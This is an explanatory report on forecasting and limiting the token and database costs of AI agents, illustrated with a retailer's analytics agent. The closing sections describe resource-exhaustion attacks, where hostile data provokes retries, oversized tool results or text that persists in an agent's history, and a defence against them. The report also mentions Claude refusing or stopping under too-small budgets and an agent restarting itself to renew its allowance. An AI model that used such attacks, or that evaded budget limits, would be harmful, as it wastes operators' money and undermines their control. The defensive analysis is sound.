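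The researchers trained a small language model to use these estimates and tested it on 1,523 questions about 11 databases. The tightest budget allowed the agent to run one query, read 80 tokens of results and use 250,000 steps of database work. Its accuracy under that budget was 3.4 percentage points higher than the same model's before this training. The next tightest budget allowed two queries, 250 tokens and 600,000 steps, and the gain was 3.6 points.

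The estimates accounted for only part of that gain. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained one version of the agent with the estimates and the option to rewrite queries, and another with neither. The first scored 34.5% and 37.2% under the two budgets, about two points more than the second. The estimates help most when the agent can run very few queries. With the loosest budget, the agent scored 1.4 points lower than a version that the researchers rewarded only for correct answers.

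Total database work rose by about 0.8%, even though the agent used roughly 5% fewer tokens. Rewritten queries did take much less work when they helped the agent correctly answer a question it would otherwise have got wrong, but those cases include only successes. Showing the agent estimates might give the retailer more answers from the same allowance, but protecting the checkout page would still require a smaller allowance.

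Choosing between estimates can also make errors worse. Leis and colleagues describe a problem that database researchers call "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance". IBM's researchers found it when they built a database that learned from the queries it had run. The database had the true cost of plans it had tried and only estimates for the rest. If the estimate for an untried plan was too low, that plan looked better than the one already tried, and the database switched to it.

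An agent that keeps rewriting a query until the estimate looks acceptable could do the same. Suppose it writes ten versions that would each really take 60 seconds, with estimates ranging from 6 seconds to 600. The version with the lowest estimate has the largest underestimate, and if the agent picks it, a gate set at 10 seconds admits it. The more versions the agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that the database misjudges. The retailer should therefore count refused attempts and keep the runtime limit for every query, however low its estimate.

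## How well can the cost of a whole agent task be predicted?

A database can estimate the resources a query will use because the whole query exists before it runs. When the retailer asks its agent why sales fell in one city, most of the queries and model calls the agent will need don't exist yet. The agent may finish in five calls if the third query shows that a shop closed in March, but it may need forty if that query shows that the sales records spell the city's name three different ways. On each call, the model rereads everything before it.

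### How much the same task varies

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token use differs between runs. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each made four attempts at every one of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench.

On average, the longest of the four runs, measured in tokens, used about twice as many as the shortest. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many as another. Bugs that took more tokens on average also varied more from run to run, so a forecast is least reliable where an error matters most. The models that predict the resource use of database queries had the same weakness.

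More expensive runs were rarely more successful. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents much more often reopened files they had already read and edited files they had already changed. Each comparison is between runs on the same bug, so harder bugs can't explain this. But an early mistake may make a run both long and unsuccessful, so the result doesn't prove that stopping long runs early would be harmless.

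The number of tokens an agent uses on a task it can't solve depends on its model. All eight models solved 230 of the bugs, and none solved another 100. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 500,000 more tokens on the unsolved bugs than on the ones every model solved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more.

Human judgement of difficulty is a weak guide to token use. Experts had rated each bug by how long a developer would need to fix it, and Bai and colleagues compared these ratings with token use. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.32, where 1 means that two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 means that they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. If there were no ties, the ratings would have put 66% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. About 7% of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

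### Asking the agent

Models predicted their own token use poorly in a study by Bai and colleagues. Each model inspected the code, optionally ran existing tests, and forecast how many tokens it would use to fix the bug, without attempting the fix. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so even the best forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation in actual use (0.39² ≈ 0.15).

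All the models underestimated token use, especially for input tokens, where their forecasts stayed modest even when real use reached millions. The researchers had shown the models a worked example, which may have influenced their forecasts. Without it, the two models that still followed the instructions underestimated by more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Making the forecast also uses tokens. With GPT-5.2, the forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a third as much. With two older Claude models, it cost more than twice as much as the task.

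Newer models err in the other direction when they forecast time, usually overestimating it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 how long each of 222 tasks would take them, and timed separate runs of the same tasks. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, depending on the model, and 63% to 83% were too high. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports overestimates of four to seven times, often because a model predicted minutes for a task that finished in seconds. The retailer therefore can't use a single multiplier to correct an agent's forecasts of both tokens and time.

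The time forecasts in *AgentTime* rose roughly in proportion to actual running time, so they may help distinguish a ten-minute task from a three-hour one. Such forecasts are less useful when a task's apparent complexity is a poor guide to its running time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, models did no better than chance at picking the longer of two such tasks.

An agent learns more as it works, so it could revise its forecast along the way. Lin and colleagues showed five models the beginnings of their own recorded runs. At each turn, the models had to either give a range for how much more of the budget the task would need or declare it impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, forecasts were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still expected success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

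Although the warnings came late, stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask the question at every turn, which can be substantial.

### Updating the forecast during a run

An ordinary program can make the forecast without calling a language model. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained such a program on records of earlier runs. It makes a forecast before the task starts and updates it after each of the agent's model calls, using evidence such as the size of the last prompt, failed tests and the items left on the agent's to-do list. On bug-fixing tasks, all the forecasts for one run took a total of 33 milliseconds.

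TokenCast divides a run into segments of one or more calls. It describes each segment by its number of calls, *n*, the growth in the prompt, *g*, and a remainder, *b*. If the segment's first prompt has *L* tokens and the whole segment uses *C*, then

*b* = *C* − *nL*

The remainder is what the segment uses beyond rereading its starting prompt at every call. When segment B follows segment A, the calls and the growth simply add up, but the remainders need an extra term:

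*b* = *b*_A + *b*_B + *n*_B × *g*_A

The last term is there because every call in B has to reread what A added. Suppose the retailer's agent starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 to the prompt at each call and writes 500 tokens per call:

| | Segment A | Segment B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Starting prompt | 10,000 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Growth in the prompt | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
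| Remainder | 7,500 | 3,000 | 22,500 |
| Total tokens | 37,500 | 35,000 | 72,500 |

The combined remainder is 7,500 + 3,000 + 2 × 6,000 = 22,500. Adding five readings of the original 10,000 tokens gives 72,500, which equals the sum of the two totals.

Under the rule, a large result adds its full length to every later call. If the last query in A returned a table of 20,000 extra tokens, two further calls would use 40,000 more tokens, and 30 further calls would use 600,000 more. The arithmetic is exact, but the program still has to predict how many calls remain and how many tokens each will add.

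A small setback can greatly increase the number of tokens a task uses. In one recorded run, the model Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about a long document in its first call, which used 131,000 tokens. It then failed to save the answer because a file with that name already existed. Fixing this and checking the result took five more calls, each of which reread the document, and brought the total to 787,000 tokens. TokenCast had forecast 526,000 at the start and raised the forecast to 835,000 after the failed save.

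Ouyang and colleagues evaluated TokenCast on 11,712 recorded runs, in which six models worked on 240 tasks. The tasks involved software bugs, questions that required searching, exam questions and questions about long documents. For each of the 24 combinations of model and task type, they compared TokenCast with the best of four other methods, one of which was to ask the agent for a prediction. Once a run was under way, TokenCast's average error was 27.8% lower. Before the start, its average error was 2.2% higher, and another method did better in 15 of the 24 combinations.

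The figures for GPT-5.4 on software bugs show what these percentages mean in tokens:

| | Before the start | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Average use still to come | 475,600 | 286,300 |
| Error from guessing the median of past tasks | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| Error of the best other method | 152,000 | 115,000 |
| Error of TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Before a task started, TokenCast's error was 30% of the average total use, and during the run it was 28% of the average remaining use. For Qwen3.8-27B, this percentage rose slightly, from 31% to 34%. Relative to its size, the rest of a task is therefore about as hard to predict as the whole task was. The forecast of total use improves during the run largely because more of that use has already happened.

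TokenCast also gives a range meant to contain 90% of outcomes. In tests on tasks that agents repeated many times, the ranges given before the start contained 82% of outcomes, and those given during the run contained 91%. When agents supplied their own ranges before starting, only 53% of outcomes fell inside. TokenCast's coverage was better partly because its ranges were very wide, averaging 752,500 tokens before the start and 379,100 during the run. A range of 100,000 to 850,000 tokens, for example, doesn't help the retailer much in setting a task's budget.

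The program also needs records of similar work. When its training data included no tasks of the same kind, the error in its forecasts during a run was 47% higher than in the agent's own forecasts. After the program was trained on 20 tasks of that kind, its error was 15% lower than the agent's. A retailer would therefore have to record a few dozen of its own analyses before relying on such forecasts.

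### Stopping runs that are likely to exceed their budget

A fixed budget stops a run only after the money is spent. A rule that forecasts usage can stop it earlier, when the amount used plus the amount expected exceeds the budget. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 288 recorded runs in which GPT-5.4 tried to fix software bugs. They replayed each run under seven budgets and noted where each method would have stopped it. The rule could use a low, middle or high forecast of the remaining tokens. For each budget, they chose the version that saved the most on other runs without reducing the number that finished.

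The forecasts saved 21.3% of tokens on average, and the same share of runs finished as under the fixed budgets. The saving was largest when the budget was tight, because more runs were heading past it:

| Budget in tokens | Runs that finished | Average use with a fixed budget | Average use with forecasts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30.2% | 154,700 | 101,100 | 34.6% |
| 277,000 | 59.7% | 210,400 | 165,000 | 21.6% |
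| 604,000 | 89.9% | 280,700 | 258,800 | 7.8% |

Asking the agent for a new forecast after every call would have used too many tokens to be worthwhile. In the same replay, those forecasts alone used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, almost as many as TokenCast's runs used in total.

A replay can show where a rule would have stopped an old run, but not how the agent would have reacted to the rule. An agent that learns it is likely to exceed its budget might take a shorter route, save a partial answer or make a careless guess. People may react too, and their reactions can add to the cost. If an agent stops after 100,000 tokens and the retailer restarts the task with a larger budget, the retailer pays for the first part of the task twice.

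The replay also counted a run as finished if it reached its recorded end, whether or not it fixed the bug. In the recordings, GPT-5.4 fixed only 36% to 41% of the bugs, depending on the software that ran it. Equal completion therefore doesn't show that both methods would have fixed the same number of bugs.

### Better descriptions and trial runs

The retailer can change a task's cost by describing it differently. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, wrote 12 descriptions of each of five bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Kimi K3 attempted each description 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

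The full description had eight sections, including requirements, edge cases and concrete examples of correct behaviour. Cutting it to a short statement of what the user needed raised the cost by 29.7%. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 5.1% to 58.7% and a 95% interval that just includes zero. The increase varied between tasks, from 13% to 115%.

Extra length did not explain the saving. Removing the concrete examples increased the number of calls by 7%, while removing the requirements, edge cases or any of three other sections had no measurable effect. At low thinking effort, four of the five bugs cost least to fix when the description was the raw output of a failing test, excluding a version that gave the agent the solution. For the retailer, this suggests including the months and sales figures that look wrong instead of adding general instructions.

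Thinking effort had a larger effect than the description. The average cost rose from about $0.12 a run at the lowest setting to $0.56 at the highest.

A fuller description made runs cheaper, but the costs of identical runs still typically varied by a factor of 1.34. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve and a typical run costs $1, about two thirds of runs cost between $0.75 and $1.34. On the same assumption, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold difference that Bai and colleagues measured. A thirtyfold difference would be practically impossible, so the most extreme runs can't be predicted from the ordinary spread.

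Smékal then tested whether one cheap trial could predict what a task would cost with other descriptions and levels of effort. The method learns from other tasks how the settings compare in cost, and scales this to the result of the trial:

forecast = cost of trial × (cost of new setting on other tasks / cost of trial setting on other tasks)

If a trial at low effort costs $0.11 and the highest effort costs five times as much on other tasks, the forecast is $0.55. Smékal left out each of the five tasks in turn and predicted its costs from the other four:

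| Trial runs | Cost of trials | Median error | Forecasts within 50% of actual cost | Margin needed to cover 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 161% | 25% | Not given |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% | 1.9 times |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% | 1.8 times |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% | 1.7 times |

Most of the benefit comes from the first trial. The 161% error without a trial partly reflects the small sample, since the tasks' median costs ranged from $0.11 to $1.16 and each forecast used only four of them. The test covered only five bugs and one model, so it can't show how well the method would work elsewhere.

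The margin in the last column covers a setting's average cost, and single runs vary around that average. With one trial, a budget based on the $0.55 forecast would have to be about $1.05 to cover the average in 90% of cases, and somewhat higher to cover most individual runs.

A trial is also a complete attempt at the task, and most attempts in this experiment succeeded, so a trial may already answer a question the retailer will ask only once. The method is more useful for predicting the cost of a weekly report that always uses the same prompt, or for deciding whether to repeat an analysis with more thinking. If the task changes prices or orders, the retailer should run the trial on a copy of the database.

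### What the forecasts are good enough for

These forecasts are accurate enough for decisions in which a mistake does little harm. If the retailer asks for approval before running the tasks with the highest forecasts, a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time. The retailer can also rank a batch of tasks by forecast and leave those that look expensive until night. Some tasks will be ranked wrongly, but the whole batch will still get done.

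A forecast can also help revise a limit during a run. Suppose a task has a budget of 500,000 tokens, has used 200,000, and is forecast to need between 50,000 and 150,000 more. The retailer could lend 100,000 to another agent and keep a margin of 50,000 above the upper estimate. If the forecast rises instead, a person can decide whether the answer is worth more money before the agent runs out of tokens.

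These predictions don't guarantee a maximum cost. If the retailer ran 1,000 tasks and 82% stayed within their initial ranges, the other 180 would fall below or above them. To be sure of staying within a budget, the retailer still has to reserve the largest possible cost of each call before making it.

Two tasks that use the same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts, so a token forecast is not enough to predict the bill. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, because the provider charged little for text it had cached.

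The larger gap is that Bai, Ouyang and Smékal didn't measure the load that agents put on databases and other tools, only tokens or what they cost. A query that reads five years of sales and returns one number adds little to the prompt, so a token forecast would count it as a small step even if it slowed the checkout page. Lin and colleagues did include money, time and storage space in a simulated warehouse. For money, extrapolating from the spending so far was often about as accurate as the models' own forecasts.

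To forecast load on its database, the retailer would have to record how long queries took or how much data they read in past tasks, then train a program on those figures. Calculating the total would be simpler than for tokens, because a database doesn't repeat earlier queries when the agent sends a new one. But the number of remaining queries would be just as hard to predict, since it too depends on what the agent finds.

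## How high should a limit be, and what should happen when an agent reaches it?

The retailer can't predict exactly what a task will cost, so any limit it sets will sometimes be wrong. A lower limit stops more runs that were about to succeed, while a higher one means the retailer spends more on runs that never will. The best level depends partly on what happens to a task after the limit stops it.

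### When restarting saves money

Suppose 90% of an agent's runs cost $1 and the other 10% cost $30. The average is $3.90, and the expensive runs account for $3 of it. The retailer could instead stop every run at $2 and start the task again from the beginning. If *X* is what a run would cost without a cap and *c* is the cap, the average cost of getting one finished run is

E[min(*X*, *c*)] / P(*X* ≤ *c*)

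The numerator is the average amount spent per attempt, and the denominator is the share of attempts that finish. Here an attempt costs 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $2 = $1.10 on average and 90% finish, so the average cost per finished run is $1.10 / 0.9 ≈ $1.22.

This holds only if the $30 runs were bad luck. If one task in ten is hard and always costs $30, each restart of that task wastes another $2 and the agent never finishes it. The retailer could hedge by restarting a task only once and letting the second attempt run without a cap. The average cost per task would then be:

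| Cause of the expensive runs | No cap | $2 cap, one restart, then no cap |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | $3.90 | $1.49 |
| Half bad luck, half hard tasks | $3.90 | $2.73 |
| Hard tasks | $3.90 | $4.10 |

In the middle row, a task that reaches the $2 cap once has a 50% chance of being hard. If the second attempt also reaches the cap, the chance is 95%, so another restart would almost certainly be a waste.

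In *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993), Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman studied when to stop and restart a program that makes random choices. They proved that if the distribution of running times is known, restarting at the same well-chosen cap every time gives the shortest average running time. For an unknown distribution, they gave a sequence of caps: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ... Following this sequence takes longer on average than using the best fixed cap, but only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the best cap's average time.

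That factor can still be expensive. With caps in dollars, a task that always costs $30 would finish only at the first $32 cap, after 62 shorter attempts costing $160 in total. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) points out that the spread may differ from one problem to the next. A cap that suits the retailer's weekly sales report may therefore be wrong for an open-ended question about why sales fell.

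### Bad luck or hard tasks?

Experiments with coding agents suggest that task difficulty explains more of the variation in token use than chance does. Bai and colleagues found that agents used about 7 million more tokens on average on the bug that took the most than on the bug that took the fewest. Among four runs on the same bug, the run that used the most tokens typically used only twice as many as the run that used the fewest.

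A twofold spread is too small for restarts to help. Suppose a run costs $1 or $2 with equal probability, so the average is $1.50. If the retailer stops and restarts every run that hasn't finished at $1, the average rises to $2. Restarts could still save money in the rare cases where one run uses 30 times as many tokens as another on the same bug.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested a policy that could abandon a coding run predicted to fail at 20,000 tokens and start again with the rest of the budget. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, all 56 versions solved fewer tasks and used more tokens than continuing the original run. For one agent, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks at an average of 68,100 tokens, while the median result for restarts guided by predictions was 20.7% at 69,900 tokens.

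The main reason was that a replacement run had only 55,000 tokens left, and nearly all runs needed more than that. The experiment therefore shows that restarts fail when the remaining budget is too small for a full attempt. A budget several times the length of a normal run might give a different result. The cap itself reduced the number of tasks solved more than the restarts did, since the same agent solved 47.3% of the tasks without a cap.

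Restarting also discards the agent's work so far, as killing and requeueing a database query does. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a method that keeps the useful changes to the code but discards the reasoning that may have misled the agent. The method cut estimated energy use by 14.5% to 20.3% with three models, even after counting the energy used to predict failures. The retailer could do something similar by saving the results of finished queries, so that a new attempt doesn't have to scan five years of sales again.

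### Choosing a level from past runs

Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide to a feature that tells Claude how many tokens it has for a task, recommends first measuring how many tokens tasks use without a budget. The retailer would then set the initial budget at the 99th percentile, the amount that 99% of tasks stay within, and adjust it as needed. If the agent performs 1,000 tasks a month, about ten would exceed that level.

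This protects useful work, but it may save very little. When 10% of runs cost $30, the 99th percentile is also $30, so a cap at that level would stop none of them. The percentile also ignores what an answer is worth. A better rule compares the next dollar of spending with what it is likely to buy. Suppose a correct answer is worth $20 to the retailer, and its records of uncapped runs look like this:

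| Already spent | Runs still going | Correct answers within the next dollar | Expected value of that dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 100 | 20 | $4.00 |
| $5 | 40 | 4 | $2.00 |
| $10 | 25 | 1 | $0.80 |

At $5 another dollar is worth spending, but at $10 it isn't, so the cap belongs somewhere in between. The money already spent doesn't matter, because stopping won't recover it. The retailer should also look several dollars ahead, since some runs may need one last expensive step before they produce an answer.

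The records have to include runs that nobody stopped. If the retailer sets a cap of $5 and later checks only the records made under that cap, it will find no successes above $5 and may conclude that the cap is generous. The retailer could estimate how many successes the cap prevents by letting a small random share of tasks run to a higher limit.

### Dollars, tokens or queries

A dollar cap limits the retailer's bill, but it protects the database less as models get cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a $10 cap pays for 200 model calls today, spread over many short tasks, and each call leads to one database query. If the retailer's costs fell at that rate, the same $10 would pay for 2,600 calls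 a year later, which would send 2,600 queries to the database.

A retailer that always buys the strongest model may see a smaller fall in price. Within one long conversation, the number of calls would also grow more slowly, because each call has to process a longer history. The database still needs a limit in its own units, such as seconds of query time or bytes read, which stays the same when a model's price drops.

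Token limits are confusing because two systems can count the same run differently. In the earlier 50-call example, the model reads 2.95 million input tokens, most of them repeats. Anthropic's task budget counts text only when the model first produces or receives it, so it would count roughly 100,000 tokens. A retailer that based its task budget on the token count in its bill would set the budget about 30 times too high.

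Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limited tool calls instead. They studied agents that search the web, and argue that calls determine how much outside information an agent can gather, while the right number of tokens is hard to set in advance. For comparing costs afterwards, they added the price of the tokens to the price of the calls:

total cost = token cost + Σ (calls to each tool × price per call)

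Counting calls works reasonably well for web searches, which have a fixed price, but poorly for SQL queries, where one call may read ten rows and another five years of sales. The retailer would do better to set separate limits on dollars and query time, and stop the agent when it reaches either one.

### What to do at the limit

The simplest response is to stop the agent. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, describes limits on dollars and on turns, which are rounds of tool use. Neither limit is set by default. When a run reaches one, the program returns an error, the cost so far and a session identifier, but no final answer. In the guide's example, an agent runs some failing tests, reads the code, fixes it and runs the tests again. A limit of two turns would stop the agent after it read the code but before it fixed anything, and the user would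 still pay for those turns.

Returning partial work avoids some of that waste if the agent still has enough budget to write it up. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) compared two ways of ending a model's work on maths problems. Cutting the model off at its token limit often left no answer or a wrong one. Telling it shortly before the limit to conclude was more accurate in every combination of test set and prompt style. The study tested single replies without tools, but an agent has the same problem on a larger scale.

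The retailer could therefore block further queries once $8.50 of a $10 budget is spent, leaving enough to reserve the $1.24 that a final call might cost after a long run. The agent should report which questions it didn't get to. Otherwise, someone may think "no shop closures found" covers every shop when the agent checked only half of them.

Pausing to wait for a person makes sense when the next step is expensive or risky. The agent should close its transactions and connections first, because it could otherwise hold a lock for as long as it waits. A pause of more than five minutes also makes the next model call more expensive, because the prompt cache will have expired.

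The agent could also switch to a method that uses fewer resources, such as a smaller model or a less exact query. Liu and colleagues, whose study of agents' database use included the coffee retailer's question, suggest that the database could propose alternatives, though they didn't test the idea. It might warn that a query would use a lot of resources and suggest covering only California instead of the whole country, or offer the result of a similar query that another agent has just run. An approximate answer may be enough to decide where to look next, but the retailer shouldn't use one to reorder stock without knowing how far off it could be.

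Resuming later preserves the most work. Anthropic's toolkit can reload a stopped session with its full history and a higher limit. Resuming is safest if a person or a separate program first checks that the agent was making progress. Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code* explains that users with an enterprise seat see a message with the time their allowance resets. An agent that restarts itself at that time could use the new allowance to continue the loop that exhausted the old one. Users who pay by the token have no hard stop.

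### Telling the agent what it has left

An agent that is told its remaining budget could choose steps that use less of it and finish before the budget runs out. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this with a small addition called Budget Tracker. It gives the agent instructions at the start for adapting to a large or small budget, and after each tool result it shows how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain.

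With limits of 100 searches and 100 page visits, the tracker raised accuracy for all three models tested on all three sets of search questions. The gains were small, between 1 and 3 percentage points, and several were within the variation between repeated runs. Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set show how the tracker changed the agent's behaviour:

| Limit per tool | Tracker | Correct | Searches used | Cost per question |
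|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.77 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 cents |

The researchers compare the last two rows, where the agent with the tracker achieved similar accuracy for 31% less money, mostly because its limit was lower. With the same limit of 10, the agent with the tracker cost 31% more than the one without it and got more answers right, partly because it used more of the searches it was allowed.

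In the same study, agents without the tracker often stopped with most of their searches unused, after concluding that their answer was good enough or that they were stuck. BATS, a fuller system that plans around the budget and checks its own answers, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these questions from 12.6% to 24.6% with limits of 100. It reached only 18.7% when it stopped at its first verified answer. The rest of the gain came from using the remaining budget for new attempts.

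This is good for a company that wants the best answer its money can buy, but showing an agent a large budget may increase the load on a shared database. The retailer should therefore show the agent a budget it is willing to let the agent use up.

Anthropic has built a similar countdown into its models. As of June 2026, its task budgets were a test feature on four Claude models. The model receives a count of its remaining tokens and tries to finish before they run out. The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would do more harm than finishing it. A separate setting strictly limits the length of each reply, but not the number of replies.

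A budget that is obviously too small can make Claude refuse the task, do only a small part of it or stop early. Anthropic's example is giving Claude several hours of programming work with a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest it accepts. An agent that refuses at once wastes less money than one that fails halfway, but its owner may mistake the refusal for a fault in the model.

The countdown can also be wrong. If the retailer's program replaces a long history with a summary, Anthropic's servers have no record of how much the agent used before the summary. The program has to send the remaining amount, or the countdown starts again from the full budget. If the program sends a reduced amount but also resends the whole history, the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes too soon.

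Training may make agents better at using such information. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on a box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy at judging whether it could still succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but the ranges it gave for the remaining tokens contained the true amount only 47% of the time. Models trained on one kind of task kept 17% to 36% of their score on another, so a retailer would probably need examples of its own tasks for training.

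Telling an agent how much work its next query is likely to create for the database may not reduce the load either. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, it led to more correct answers but barely changed the database's total work.

### How an attacker can use retries

A limit does little good if the agent gets a new allowance each time it fails. If the limit is $5 per attempt and the agent restarts automatically, ten failures cost $50. Someone who controls data the agent reads, such as a supplier whose price list it downloads, can cause those failures on purpose. The attacker doesn't need a password or a fault in the agent, because retrying after an error is normal behaviour.

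*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a resource-exhaustion attack. Besides provoking errors, an attacker can make a tool return far more text than the task needs, or add text to the agent's history that the agent has to reread on every later call. The agent may still finish its task correctly, which makes the attack hard to notice. The paper cites earlier research in which such an attack raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times.

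Refusing all retries would stop the losses from repeated errors, but one brief network fault could then end a useful task, and an attacker could disrupt the retailer's work by causing a single error. A defence has to allow some recovery without letting failures increase the total.

### The Bounded Autonomy defence

Chen and colleagues give control of the budget to the Host, a trusted program outside the agent. Before a task begins, the Host divides it into a fixed set of subtasks and records which ones depend on others. For a product return, these might be finding the order, checking that the customer may return it and issuing the refund. The agent decides how to carry out each subtask but can't add new ones, since each would bring more budget.

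The Host unlocks a subtask only after checking that the ones before it are complete. It checks the company's own records, for example by looking for the refund in the order system, and ignores any claim of success from the agent or a tool. It then replaces the conversation so far with a short list of facts and remaining duties. This removes most of what an attacker may have added to the history.

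Each subtask receives a token budget once. Retrying, restarting or renaming the agent doesn't produce another. To choose the amount, the Host uses records of normal runs, and it has to allow for reservations as well as actual use. Suppose a subtask took three calls:

| Call | Reserved | Actually used | Credit needed when it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 12,000 | 35,000 |
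| 3 | 40,000 | 14,000 | 62,000 |

The calls used 36,000 tokens in total, but a budget of 36,000 would have blocked the last one. The subtask needed a budget of 62,000, which is the 22,000 used before that call plus the 40,000 reserved for it.

From each past task, the Host takes the subtask that needed the most credit. It finds the 95th percentile of these figures and adjusts it according to how far similar estimates missed on tasks left out of the calculation. If the result is *Y* and the new subtask's first call has to reserve *q*, the budget is

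*B* = 1.02 × max(*Y*, *q*)

The adjustment requires at least 19 past tasks. It is a rule based on experience and does not guarantee that 95% of normal subtasks will fit within the limit.

All calls pass through a gateway, which reserves tokens before each call and adjusts the total to match actual use afterwards. It also checks for repeated errors, identical calls and long stretches without progress. If it detects one of these, or if a subtask runs out of budget, the Host freezes normal work.

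The agent can then continue only from a separate recovery pool. In the experiments, this pool held 10% of the task's total budget and allowed three recovery attempts per task. Nothing refills it, not even a successful recovery. With a total budget of 500,000 tokens, normal work could use at most 450,000 and recovery at most 50,000, however many errors an attacker provoked.

Before each recovery attempt, the Host determines what the interrupted subtask did. It keeps changes that succeeded, allows the agent to repeat those that definitely didn't happen, and forbids a blind retry when the outcome is unclear. The agent resumes with a new history built from verified facts, without the suspicious material.

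Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 simulated tasks, most of them customer-service work in areas such as airlines, retail and telecoms. The comparison agent had the same subtasks but none of the budgets, checks or recovery rules. Without an attack, the defence made little difference. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both versions completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens on average. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defended agent completed 86% of tasks and the comparison agent 83%, and they used nearly the same number of tokens. Results in individual areas varied more. Qwen's success on retail tasks fell from 69% to 64% with the defence, a difference of two tasks out of 39.

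These are the results for Qwen under the strongest version of each attack:

| Attack | Average tokens without the defence | With the defence | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Extra text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The defence worked very well against large results, cutting use by 77%. Against extra text in the history, it cut token use by 22.5%, but success fell from 57% to 43%, so the attacker wasted less money but disrupted more work. Savings were similar with DeepSeek, and success was lower under the strongest attacks of all three kinds.

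The saving against repeated errors was only 5%. The simulated attacker caused at most four errors per task and then stopped, so even the undefended agent didn't waste much. The strict limit on recovery would matter most against an attacker who never stops, and the experiment didn't include one.

Recovery was essential to these results. Chen and colleagues also ran the defence without it and compared how many tasks the agent completed, averaged over all strengths of each attack:

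| Attack | With recovery | Without recovery | Share of the recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large tool result | 64% | 23% | 19% |
| Extra text that stays in the history | 58% | 21% | 39% |
| Repeated errors | 55% | 31% | 32% |

A small reserve was therefore enough to rescue many tasks that the budgets and checks would otherwise have ended. The experiment can't show how much the other parts contributed, because the comparison agent had none of them. When tool results were large, simply capping their size might have achieved much of the saving.

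For the guarantee to hold, the retailer also has to trust that the attacker cannot change the Host, the gateway or the records the Host uses to check progress. It must also trust that every call passes through the gateway and that the model's provider enforces reply limits and reports usage accurately. If a call uses more than its reservation, the Host stops the task, but the guarantee no longer holds for that run.

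The Host also needs a way to check whether a subtask is complete. A refund is easy to check because it appears in the order system, but no record can confirm that an agent has correctly explained why sales fell in one city. For that kind of work, the Host could check only that certain queries ran or that a report exists, and an agent could pass both checks without having learned anything useful.

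The main budget counts only tokens, so the database depends on other limits. The experiments allowed 400 tool calls per task, with up to 120 seconds for each call and 35 minutes for the whole task. If every call were a query that ran for the full 120 seconds, one task could use more than 13 hours of query time, averaging 23 queries at once. The retailer would have to set much lower limits on its own database. It would also need a daily limit across all tasks, because an attacker who can start new tasks, by messaging a customer-service agent for instance, gets a new budget with each one.
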